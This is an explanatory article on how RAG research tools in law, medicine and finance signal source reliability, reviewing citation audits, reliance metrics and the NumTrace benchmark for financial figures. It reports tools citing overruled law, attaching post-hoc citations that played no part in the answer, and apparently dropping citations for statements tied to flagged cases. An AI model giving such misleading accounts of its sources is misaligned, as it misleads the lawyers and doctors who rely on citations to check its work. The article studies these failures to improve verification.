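# Signalling source reliability to professionals who use retrieval-augmented AI tools

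## What a professional needs to know about a retrieved source

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents that a search step has fetched and placed in its input. The documents may be court decisions, medical articles or company filings, and the answer usually cites them. Lawyers, doctors and financial analysts use RAG tools because a language model alone can produce statements with no source, or with an invented one. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two publishers that dominate legal research in the United States, both sell RAG tools that search their own databases.

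A professional can't judge from a citation alone whether an answer is usable. The linked document may be out of date, concern a different company, or have played no part in producing the sentence beside it. A reliability signal is anything the tool shows about these matters, such as a link, a highlighted passage, a warning flag, a grade or a confidence label. The signals a tool can show depend on how much information about the source it keeps as it processes the document and generates the answer.

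### From a question to a cited answer

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research tools, compares retrieval to an open-book exam. When asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model without retrieval generates a date from patterns in its training data, while a RAG tool first looks up the case and gives the model the record. Finding the record and passing it to the model takes several steps, and each can lose information about the source.

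Before anyone asks a question, developers cut the documents into short passages, or chunks, often a few hundred characters long. An encoder turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. But a clause cut out of a contract often no longer names the parties. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured the effect on a pool of 362 documents, using questions about non-disclosure agreements. More than 95% of the chunks returned by a standard search came from the wrong document. For a question about an agreement with Evelozcity, the search returned the heading of an agreement with ROI Corporation. Placing a 150-character summary of the whole document in front of each chunk roughly halved the rate of wrong documents in their tests. Summaries that followed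 a prompt designed with two legal experts did no better than generic ones.

Splitting a source into passages can also separate a provision from the words that give it force. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026), a survey of legal retrieval, gives an example from Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution. One item only names religious entities and temples. What is prohibited, and who is bound by the prohibition, can be found only in the article's opening clause and the items in between.

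Users rarely type everything needed to identify the right document. Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example "What risks does the company identify related to supply chain disruptions?", which names neither the company nor the year. They worked with 10-K filings, the annual reports that listed American companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These filings follow a template and reuse wording from year to year, so many companies and years have near-identical passages.

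The tool then encodes the question as a vector *q* and scores every chunk vector *c* by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) ÷ (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The retriever keeps the few chunks with the highest scores. The scoring formula doesn't account for company, date or court unless somebody has put that information into the vectors. Yousuf and colleagues tested the effect of adding such information, using 25 filings from five technology companies. When they used the text alone and one of their two encoders, the top five chunks included a passage that supported the answer for only a third of the general questions. For about one question in five, none of the five chunks came from the right company and year. The filings already contained labels such as company, year, section and type of form. When the researchers merged a vector for these labels with the vector for the text,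 the share of questions with a supporting passage rose to 63%.

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that common RAG methods retrieve text by semantic rather than legal similarity. A trial court opinion that repeats the user's words can therefore rank above the controlling supreme court decision. Developers can correct for this by giving weight to the court's rank and the network of citations between cases. Many tools also re-rank the results with a second model before passing them on. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), on questions about statutes, describes a ranking model that moved newer text up even where the content gave no reason to, enough to shift the average publication year of the top results. A lawyer who needs the law as it stood in 2015 may therefore find later versions ranked above the one that applied then.

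The language model receives the question and the chosen chunks as text, but not necessarily the labels that helped the search find them. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports that adding each paper's title to its paragraphs in the search index helped the search find the right paragraphs far more often, while the model's input stayed the same. A label can therefore improve the search without reaching the model or the user's screen. *ContextNest* (2026) adds that the basic RAG design has no mechanism for tracking who wrote a document, which version the tool used or whether anyone altered it after loading. Companies can add a separate layer to keep these records. The model's training also affects its answers. Magesh and colleagues warn that where a special rule conflicts with a general one, a model may follow the general rule, which was common in its training data, instead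 of the special rule in the retrieved text.

Last, the tool attaches the citations. Some tools produce the whole answer and then search for documents that match it, while others have the model insert citations as it writes. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that citations added afterwards cannot reflect how the answer was produced, and that citations inserted during writing may do so but are not guaranteed to. The user sees only the result of these steps. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* that a search engine gives users a ranked list of links to inspect, whereas a RAG tool gives them a single composed answer whose origin is harder to see.

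### Four questions to ask of a citation

A reader who clicks on a citation may want to know any of the following:

- Does the source exist, and is it the right document in the right version? This is a question of provenance, the record of which document, passage and version a statement comes from.
- Does the cited passage contain enough to establish the statement? This is support. Sharing a subject is not enough: a page on Berlin's nightlife does not support the statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany.
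- Does the source deserve belief by the standards of the profession? This is source quality.
- Did the source influence what the model wrote? If so, the citation is a faithful one.

A retrieved source can be genuine and support an answer but still be out of date. Magesh and colleagues report that Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis research assistant, gave the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law on abortion and linked to another case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. *Reynolds* is a real decision that no court has overturned, so the citation passes a check of provenance. A reader who checks the cited passage will also find support for the answer, because the opinion describes the *Casey* standard. But the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, so the passage cannot support a statement of current law on this point. The researchers think the answer relied on the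 description in *Reynolds*, though the output alone cannot rule out that the model reproduced the standard from its training.

A lawyer who checked only whether *Reynolds* itself was still good law would have found nothing wrong. The lawyer needed a warning about the proposition, not the linked document. The product has probably changed since then. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it appears to describe older versions. But the same problem can arise in any version, because any database of case law contains sound decisions that quote law no longer in force.

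Faithful citation is the hardest of the four to check. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful when the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Support and causal effect are separate conditions, because a passage can meet either one without the other. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes a medical tool that answers a question about drug interactions from its training data and then cites a document that happens to agree. The user would see the same text if the answer had come from the document. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) uses the term "post-rationalization" for answering first and then citing whatever looks close enough.

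An unfaithful citation, one to a document the model did not use to produce its answer, can mislead a doctor even if the document is sound and supports the answer. A doctor who reads every source is little affected. But one who checks only some of them is treating the presence of a citation as evidence that the answer came from the literature, and an unfaithful citation is not evidence of that. This will matter when the literature has changed and the model's training has not, because the answer may then be out of date.

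Published audits do not always separate the four questions. Magesh and colleagues call an answer "grounded" when it cites valid and applicable law, which combines support with source quality. Computer scientists generally call an answer "grounded" when it agrees with the documents the search returned, whatever their quality. A tool could do well by that measure while citing courts from the wrong state.

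The four questions don't cover missing sources. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) separates errors of commission, such as a misquoted holding, from errors of omission, such as a controlling decision that the tool never found. Checking the citations can catch the misquotation, but a professional has to redo the research to find the missing decision, and no signal attached to a cited source will help with that.

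### What counts as a good source

A lawyer first needs to know whether a source is binding or persuasive. Georgetown Law's *Which Court Is Binding?* (2017) defines binding authority as a case, statute or regulation that a court must follow, and persuasive authority as one that it may follow. According to Scalia Law's *First Year Legal Research Guide*, primary law is binding when it comes from the same jurisdiction or from a higher court, while secondary sources such as textbooks are never binding. The same decision can therefore be binding on a court in Ohio but only persuasive in Texas, so a tool needs information about where the user is litigating before it can label a case "binding".

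The authority must also still be valid, or have been valid on the relevant date. Lawyers check this with a citator, a database service that flags whether later courts have overruled, criticised or followed a case. De Martim explains why text search cannot replace this check. An amending statute typically gives only the new wording, so someone who wants the law at a past date has to apply the amendments in order. A norm may take effect on one date and enter the official record on another. A binding decision can change the operative meaning of a constitutional clause without changing its text. Sometimes a new law displaces an old one without mentioning it, and de Martim advises that the tool should flag such cases for a lawyer rather than resolve them silently.

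In medicine, which has no binding authority of this kind, a good source is strong evidence that is still current and has not been withdrawn. Evidence grades express strength. GRADE, a system that many guideline panels use, rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. In its standard form, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, inconsistent results or too few patients. The rating applies to a body of evidence about one outcome, not to a single article. The same trial might contribute to high certainty that a drug lowers blood pressure and to very low certainty that it prevents strokes, so a single label on the trial would mislead. Professionals also need to know whether a source is current, because new guidelines replace old ones. A retrieval tool may still return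 an article after its journal has retracted it, or formally withdrawn it, because a copy loaded into the database before the retraction has the same text and matches the same questions.

For a financial analyst, the best source is normally the company's own filing, not a news report or a data vendor's summary of it. The filing should also be current, with no later amendment or restatement of the figures. The number has to belong to the right entity (the group or a subsidiary), period and unit. Not every fiscal year ends in December, and a table may give thousands where the reader assumes millions. The labels that Yousuf and colleagues attached to each chunk cover much of this. They include the company, the type of form, the section, the end of the reporting period and the filing date. For one Alphabet report, those two dates are 31 December 2023 and 31 January 2024. None of the eight labels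 gives the unit, which is usually in a table's heading and can be separated from the figures when the filing is split into chunks.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

An accurate signal can still fail to change what people do. Trust is an attitude towards a tool, and reliance is acting on its output. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with the example of a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but follow the advice because it still looks like the best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

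In one experiment, people's trust in an AI system and their use of its advice changed separately. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, received advice from the system and could then revise their judgement. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, this half switched 39% of the time, against 30% for the others, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Their average trust in the system was practically the same (4.40 on a seven-point scale, against 4.45 for the others), so a survey of trust would have missed the change.

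Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a tool marks a hundred statements as 90% certain, about ninety of them should be true. Williams also applies the term to people, calling a lawyer well calibrated when the lawyer's confidence in a tool matches what the tool can do. Williams connects this to the professional duty to understand a tool's limits, which is separate from the duty to verify its output. The lawyer's confidence has to be specific to the task, because a tool's good record in summarising contracts is a poor reason to rely on it to find precedents.

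### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting the tool's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without the tool. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each participant answer, see the tool's advice, and answer again. They exclude cases where the participant's first answer matched the tool's, and calculate two shares from the rest.

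Relative AI reliance (RAIR) concerns the cases where the person was wrong and the tool right:

RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the tool's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the tool right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) concerns the cases where the person was right and the tool wrong:

RSR = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the tool wrong

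Someone who accepts everything the tool says scores 1 on relative AI reliance (RAIR) and 0 on relative self-reliance (RSR), while someone who ignores the tool scores the reverse. A useful reliability signal has to raise one score more than it lowers the other, which a general warning to be careful is unlikely to do.

In an invented example, a lawyer answers 100 research questions, first alone and then with a RAG tool. The lawyer alone is right 60 times, and the tool is right 80 times.

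| Lawyer's first answer | Tool's answer | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | 35 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 76 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, so a firm that looked only at this number would be satisfied with the tool. RAIR is 28 ÷ 35, or 80%. RSR is only 3 ÷ 15, or 20%, because in twelve of the fifteen cases the lawyer gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The lawyer with the tool is also less accurate than the tool alone. If the lawyer had kept the right answer in twelve of those cases instead of three, accuracy would have been 85%, higher than either the lawyer or the tool achieves alone. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results of that kind.

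Simpler measures do not show the loss. In the invented case, the tool was right in 80 cases and the lawyer ended up with the right answer in 73 of them, or 91%, but in 45 of those 73 the tool changed nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, while ten reported RAIR and nine RSR. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, so there are far fewer experiments on how doctors and other professionals rely on AI.

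RAIR and RSR exclude cases where the professional's first answer agrees with the tool's, so they don't count cases where the tool confirms a mistake, such as when a lawyer who remembers *Casey* as good law receives an answer that cites it. Both measures also require a first answer, and professionals often open a research tool because they don't have one yet.

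## Citation audits of legal and medical tools

People who can't see inside a tool can still test whether the sources it cites exist and support its statements. In a citation audit, they put a fixed set of questions to the tool, save the answers with their sources, and split each answer into separate statements. An expert or another language model then compares each statement with the source cited for it. The result is either the share of unsupported statements or the share of answers with at least one fault.

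The share of a tool's statements that lack support can be much lower than the share of its answers that contain at least one such statement. If 5% of statements lack support and the errors are independent, an answer of ten statements has about a 40% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Auditors see only the finished text, so they can't tell whether a citation is faithful. They can assess source quality only if they add a test for it, and can identify missing sources only if someone has written a reference answer that names them. No lawyer or doctor uses the tool during an audit, so the fault rate doesn't show how many faults a professional would have caught.

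### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered without retrieval. They registered the questions publicly before testing, to guard against selecting questions that the tools answered badly. They tested the Westlaw product in late May 2024 and the others in March and April.

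Eighty of the questions were for general research, some from bar exam courses. Seventy had answers that depended on the court or the date, and one of these asked whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals region, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels.

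The researchers graded each answer by hand, starting with correctness. A single false statement made an answer incorrect, while a true but partial answer counted as correct. They then graded the correct answers for groundedness. Take the true statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

- With a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, it is grounded.
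- With a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, it is misgrounded.
- With no citation, it is ungrounded.

A response counted as "hallucinated" if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as "incomplete" if it was ungrounded or gave no relevant answer. Only responses that were both correct and grounded counted as accurate.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
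|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's overview *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them.

Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases and statutes, so it often had nothing to base an answer on. Its 17% hallucination rate therefore understates how often it hallucinated when it did answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the rate was about 46%, against 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were also longer than those of Lexis+ AI, averaging 350 words against 219, which gave Westlaw more chances to make a false statement, and a single false statement was enough for an answer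 to count as a hallucination.

To test the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades. The two sets of grades matched in 85.4% of cases. Some matches happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for them:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The researchers report a kappa of 0.77, which is substantial agreement for a task that involves legal judgement. Chance alone would have produced about 37% agreement.

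The 17% to 33% range includes answers that misstated the law, whatever they cited, and the researchers graded groundedness only for correct answers, so the range is not a rate of bad citations.

### Real citations, wrong law

In one of the study's examples, Lexis+ AI answered that if a driver cannot produce identification, police may make a limited search of places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It named *Arturo D.* as the case that upheld such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*. *Lopez* is a real California decision that discusses *Arturo D.*, but it overruled that case, so it contradicts the statement it was cited to support.

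A citator flag on *Lopez* would not have warned the lawyer, because *Lopez* is the decision that changed the law. The lawyer would have needed a flag on *Arturo D.*, or would have had to read *Lopez*. Lexis+ AI cited *Reynolds* for the overruled *Casey* standard and listed the case with a positive symbol from its citator. The symbol was accurate for *Reynolds*, but it misleadingly suggested that the standard in the answer was still good law.

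The researchers also sorted the hallucinated answers by likely cause, and an answer could have several. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. Inapplicable authority, such as a case from the wrong court or one that a later court had overruled, contributed to 23% of Westlaw's and 38% of those from Lexis+ AI. Poor retrieval contributed to 20% of Westlaw's and 47% of those from Lexis+ AI.

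These causes call for different signals. Westlaw stated that a court had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in content they made in the game *Second Life*. The cited passage only describes an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant. A lawyer who saw that passage highlighted beside the answer could have spotted the mistake. When the cited authority is inapplicable, the passage may still seem to support the answer, so the lawyer needs to see the court, the date and the later history of the case.

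Westlaw may also have hidden a warning it already had. Its citator, KeyCite, puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw state a proposition from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. They suspect that the product wrote the statement first, added citations afterwards and left out any case with a red flag. In one answer, a sentence on the powers of courts of equity had no citation. Its wording appeared only in the search results below the answer, in a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. If the researchers are right, the tool left out citations for the statements most likely to be false, so lawyers lost the easiest way to check them.

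### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reported the company's response that this product is not meant for researching cases and statutes and would understandably do poorly at it. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that the researchers had also quoted an executive's claim that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero" without saying that he meant a different product, which they had not tested.

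Both objections to the first version were fair. But the researchers had asked for access to the other product, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, and Thomson Reuters refused three times before granting it after the first results came out. The published article includes that product and links the quotation to it. Thomson Reuters had said Westlaw AI-Assisted Research was the right tool for the work, rather than the product tested first, but it hallucinated about twice as often.

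Thomson Reuters next objected that the study included types of question the company rarely or never sees. In its own tests, accuracy was about 90% on the kinds of question its customers ask, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. Magesh and colleagues reply that they wanted to test the marketing claim that retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination. They did not try to estimate the error rate in everyday use, which would require data on users' questions that only the vendors hold. They found hallucinations in answers to ordinary research questions as well as unusual ones.

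Both results can be right if customers mostly ask easier questions. But outsiders can't check the 90% figure. LLRX quotes a legal technology blog complaining that the vendors responded to the study with internal data they have not made public.

LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* disputes what counts as a hallucination and describes the company's promise as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues accept this claim only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* after every answer would also meet that standard. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge.

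In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024), head of product management for Westlaw, prefers "errors" to "hallucination" because people often take "hallucination" to mean only invented material. The point about wording is reasonable. Readers who take the 33% as a rate of invented cases have misunderstood it, since most of the study's published examples involve real sources that the tools misread or misapplied.

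Thomson Reuters also argued that lawyers can typically spot a wrong answer quickly with the references and KeyCite. The researchers think that checking every proposition and citation by hand would take much of the time the tool saves. An audit can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't involve watching anyone check answers.

These results all describe old products. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, after the test, and the researchers say their findings do not cover it. LLRX points out that the study also predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, released in August 2025. No independent audit of either product's legal research appears to have come out by December 2026.

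One court case shows that citation problems did not end with the older products, though a single case cannot show how often they occur. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The brief cited real authorities, unlike the filings with invented cases that have led to sanctions elsewhere, but it contained false quotations and misleading arguments that the lawyer had not checked.

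### The Vals report of October 2025

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published a more recent test, *VLAIR* (2025). It compared three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Six law firms helped write 200 questions with reference answers. Vals collected the products' responses in July 2025, when ChatGPT could already search the web. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which participant wrote them.

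At least two graders scored each response on accuracy (50% of the total), authoritativeness (40%), and clarity and presentation (10%). Authoritativeness meant the relevance, validity and strength of the cited sources. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

The legal products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They scored six points higher on authoritativeness, which suggests that access to a legal database improves the sources more than it improves the answers. ChatGPT did better on authoritativeness only for questions that needed the latest information. In one example about hospital financial assistance, ChatGPT correctly identified two of the three states with the relevant law but cited an article instead of the statutes. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

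These percentages are average points, not shares of right answers. A response earned 3 points for accuracy if it was correct, 2 if it had minor errors or omissions, 1 if it had serious errors, and 0 if it was wrong or gave no answer. Suppose one tool earns 3 points on 80% of questions and 0 on the rest, while another earns 3 points on 40% and 2 on the other 60%. Both score 80%. The first gives a wrong answer, or none, to one question in five, while the second never does, though 60% of its answers have minor errors or omissions. According to LLRX's overview, the scores of 78% to 81% mean that roughly one response in five contains errors, but this does not follow from the scores.

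The report's authoritativeness score is also a weaker test of citations than it appears to be. The graders compared the citations with a list of expected sources. Vals had removed links to the vendors' own databases to keep the products anonymous, which made those sources harder to open. The questions also specified where to look, for example in California primary law, so the products had less source selection to do.

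The choice of products may also have raised the scores, because Vals tested only products from vendors that agreed to take part and let those vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. The Vals report is therefore good evidence that some legal AI products could match or beat lawyers on written research questions in mid-2025, but it contains no results for Westlaw or Lexis.

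### SourceCheckup and medical answers

Expert grading is slow, which limited the legal studies to about 200 questions each. Wu and colleagues, whose work appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025, automated the audit for medicine with a system called SourceCheckup. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes the steps. The system:

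1. writes medical questions like those that people ask on health forums;
2. collects a model's answer and the sources it gives;
3. breaks the answer into individual statements; and
4. checks each statement against the sources to see whether they support it.

An early version of the study covered five leading models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a paper on health misinformation, the study showed that a valid link did not ensure a fully supported answer, even when the model used retrieval. This matters for tool design because a working link is the reliability signal users see most often.

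The reliability of an automated audit depends on its checking model. The researchers compared the checker's verdicts with those of doctors and found that it agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This does not show that the checker is more accurate than a single doctor, because a consensus is more reliable than any of its members. Suppose that three doctors and a model each judge 90% of the pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of the doctors will agree on 82% of the pairs. The majority of the three will be right about 97% of the time, so the model will agree with the majority on about 88% of the pairs, even though it is no more accurate than any one doctor. The comparison supports using the checker in place of a single doctor, but not treating its verdicts as settled.

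Magesh and colleagues considered this kind of automation for law but decided against it for two reasons. First, they thought that the models of the time could not reliably tell a court's holding from its passing remarks, though newer models may do better. Second, the evidence of an error is often outside the cited document, a problem that a more capable model would not solve. A checker that read only *Reynolds* would have passed the answer on abortion, so an automated legal audit would also need a citator.

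Medical sources can fail in similar ways. *Citation integrity in the AI era*, an article for medical journal editors, points out that a real and correctly described article may concern a different population or outcome, contradict the claim it is cited for, or support only a weaker conclusion. In an invented example, a tool states that an inhaler reduces hospital admissions in children with asthma and cites a real, well-run trial in which the inhaler improved lung function in adults. The trial tested the right drug for the right disease, but it included no children and did not count admissions. A doctor who reads only the title is likely to accept the citation. Showing the trial's population and outcome beside the link would let the doctor reject it without opening the article.

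### OpenEvidence and similar tools

OpenEvidence answers clinical questions from medical literature and lists its references. It is free for verified health professionals in the United States and Canada. Several evaluations appeared in 2026, but they assessed different aspects of its citations.

*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026) checked whether the references that models cited when answering questions about surgery for a malformation of the urethra exist. Two reviewers verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations. For DeepSeek, a general-purpose model, they verified 4 of 39 and classed 13 as fabricated. Most of the citations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were general mentions of guidelines, too vague to look up.

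This is a clear advantage for OpenEvidence on provenance, but the sample is small. If the citations are independent of one another, finding no failures in 47 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The reviewers were checking whether the cited sources existed, so the inhaler trial would have passed.

*Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026) mainly evaluated answers. Eleven clinicians in six countries, who also wrote the paper, tested OpenEvidence on ten common clinical cases in mid-2025. In 88% of their 80 ratings, the answer was completely or almost entirely accurate. The median rating was strong agreement that the references suited the case. But that rating covered the reference list as a whole, which can be suitable even if one of its entries fails to support the sentence that cites it.

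Their comparison between countries, however, found that most of the references came from the United States and none from the Global South, even when the question named the clinician's location. For a feverish child in Kenya, OpenEvidence did not list malaria among the possible diagnoses. Each citation in such an answer may be real and support its statement, so a statement-by-statement audit would miss the problem. A label showing the country and population behind each reference would at least give the doctor a reason to look further.

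In *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, Kremer, Langballe and colleagues (2026) rated the diagnoses that the three tools gave for 60 patient descriptions. Prof. Valmed is a retrieval tool certified as a medical device in Europe. OpenEvidence's first suggestion matched the true diagnosis in 35% of cases, ChatGPT's in 27% and Prof. Valmed's in 23%, but no difference between any two tools was statistically significant.

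The researchers commented on the citations but did not score them. OpenEvidence consistently displayed relevant references, and ChatGPT gave none. Although it is certified as a medical device, Prof. Valmed frequently returned references that seemed unrelated, often from drug information sheets. These sheets are real, official documents, but they describe medicines and can't establish which rare disease a patient has.

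The evaluations also disagree about whether OpenEvidence is better than general-purpose models. Benjamin and colleagues mention two recent comparisons, one in which leading general models beat it at every stage and another in which raters found its answers more accurate and better sourced. None of these evaluations reports what share of OpenEvidence's statements are supported by their cited sources, which a doctor deciding whether to open the references would most want to know.

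### Why rates from different audits cannot be compared

Audits use different criteria for a good citation, so the same citation could raise a tool's score in one audit and lower it in another. The hypospadias study would count the inhaler trial as verifiable because the trial exists. The trial would probably also pass in *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* (2026), which counted a reference as relevant if it supported its assigned topic. It might receive the middle grade in *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* (2026), a test on exam questions about gum disease, where that grade covers both small bibliographic mistakes and partial support for the claim. *Prompt matters* (2024), a study of chatbot answers in urology, would record a real source with hallucinated information, because the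 article does not contain what the tool attributed to it. SourceCheckup would probably class the statement as unsupported.

Legal audits differ in the same way. Magesh and colleagues classed a correct answer as hallucinated if it relied on an overruled case. In the Vals scoring, a relevant citation to law that has since been amended or superseded can still earn two of the three points for authoritativeness.

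Audit results also depend on what is counted. Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers, SourceCheckup counts pairs of statements and sources, the hypospadias study counted references, and Vals averaged points. Long answers score worse when one fault is enough to fail the whole answer. A tool that often declines to answer scores well if the audit counts only false statements, but poorly if the audit gives no points for declining, as Vals generally did.

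Repeating the same audit may give a different result. In *OpenEvidence*, a review for health librarians, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) put one question about cervical screening to the tool's in-depth research mode in April 2026 and again in May. The first answer had 13 references and the second had 23. Vals put each question to each product at least three times to reduce the effect of this variation. Auditors who ask each question only once need to ask many questions to distinguish a weak tool from an unlucky answer.

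A comparison between tools is sound when it uses the same questions, graders and test period. The 2024 comparison of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw meets most of these conditions, although the tests were about a month or two apart. Comparing Lexis+ AI's 65% with the 78% to 81% for the products in the Vals report meets none of them.

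## Audits of the figures in financial answers

A link to a company filing shows an analyst where a tool found a number, but not what the number refers to. Filings contain many similar figures for different firms, years and accounts, so a tool can copy a figure exactly and still give a wrong answer.

In one test, GPT-6 Astra had to find how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, which appears in a holdings report but is the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "right number, wrong account" error.

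Searching the cited source for 256 would not catch the mistake, because the number appears there. Comparing the answer with a reference answer would reveal the mistake, but not whether the model had miscopied a digit or reported the wrong firm's shares.

Such errors can go undetected even when a system keeps a careful record of its sources. *An Auditable LLM-RAG Architecture for Financial Document Intelligence and Decision Support* (Cosentino, Squillace and Marozzo, 2026) describes a system that stores the document version, passage and position behind each citation, so that a firm can later justify a conclusion. In the paper's test, 97.8% of citations led back to a stored passage. But the system checks numbers only by looking for the same figure in the retrieved text, so it would accept the 256 shares.

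### How NumTrace scores a figure

NumTrace has 540 questions, which the tools answer from a fixed copy of 2,163 documents from the SEC's public database. Of the questions, 120 are about the financial statements of 30 large American companies. Another 200 are about deferred compensation, pay that executives have earned but will receive later. The remaining 220 are about Form 13F, on which large investment managers report their holdings each quarter.

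The researchers define what a number refers to, its "binding", by five properties. The three tools they tested made mistakes on all of them:

- **Entity and scope:** GPT-6 Astra gave one firm's 256 shares as the holding of the Point72 group.
- **Concept:** Claude Opus 5.5 gave ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within one year ($4,892 million) as all its debt due within one year ($4,955 million).
- **Period:** DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took a Microsoft debt figure from a first-quarter report and gave it as the figure for the end of the fiscal year.
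- **Unit:** Claude read a JPMorgan column in dollars as thousands of dollars, so $542 became "$0.54 million".

NumTrace gives each number in an answer three verdicts. The value verdict covers whether the digits and arithmetic match the cited source, ignoring scale. The binding verdict covers whether the number refers to what the answer presents it as. The JPMorgan figure passes on value but fails on binding because its error is one of scale. The support verdict covers whether the source backs both the number and its meaning, and whether the source is a primary filing that no later version has replaced, so it includes part of source quality.

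For *N* scored claims, let *V* be 1 if a claim passes on value and 0 if it fails, and let *B* be the same for binding. The rate of "right number, wrong account" errors is:

rate = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *V*ᵢ(1 − *B*ᵢ)

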